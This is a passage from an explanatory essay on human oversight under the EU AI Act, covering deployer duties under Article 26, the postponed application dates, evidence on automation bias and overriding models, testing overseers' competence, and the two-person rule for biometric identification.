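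The European Commission's *Article 26* places a general duty on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, but it doesn't define "necessary".

Neither article applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It also relaxed a separate duty to train staff in the use of AI. Under the amended wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, employers must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in anyone.

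In experiments, awareness of automation bias has been a weak safeguard. In the ChatGPT trial, planted errors lowered doctors' scores despite their training. Like the warnings discussed earlier, awareness helps little when a reviewer doesn't know enough to tell which answer to doubt.

The right to override a system has the same limit. In the study by Shi and colleagues, always overruling the model would have done more harm than good. An overseer with authority but no knowledge of the subject would satisfy much of Article 14 and could make the results worse. Article 26 is closer to what the evidence supports, if deployers read "necessary competence" as tested knowledge of the exact subject. A looser reading would let a hospital appoint an expert in a related field, or someone whose only qualification is a course on AI.

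Deployers could test overseers' competence directly by giving them a mixture of sound and false answers and measuring how often they catch the false ones and how often they wrongly reject the sound ones. The law doesn't require such tests, and it doesn't address whether overseers learn how their decisions turned out. Without that feedback, people may go on trusting a system that keeps making mistakes.

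The two-person rule for biometric identification has better support, because it requires separate checks. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both miss 16%. The voting results from the debate experiments also support collecting verdicts independently rather than after discussion. But two people with the same gap in knowledge will tend to miss the same errors, so a second lay reviewer would add little on a question about linezolid that neither understood.
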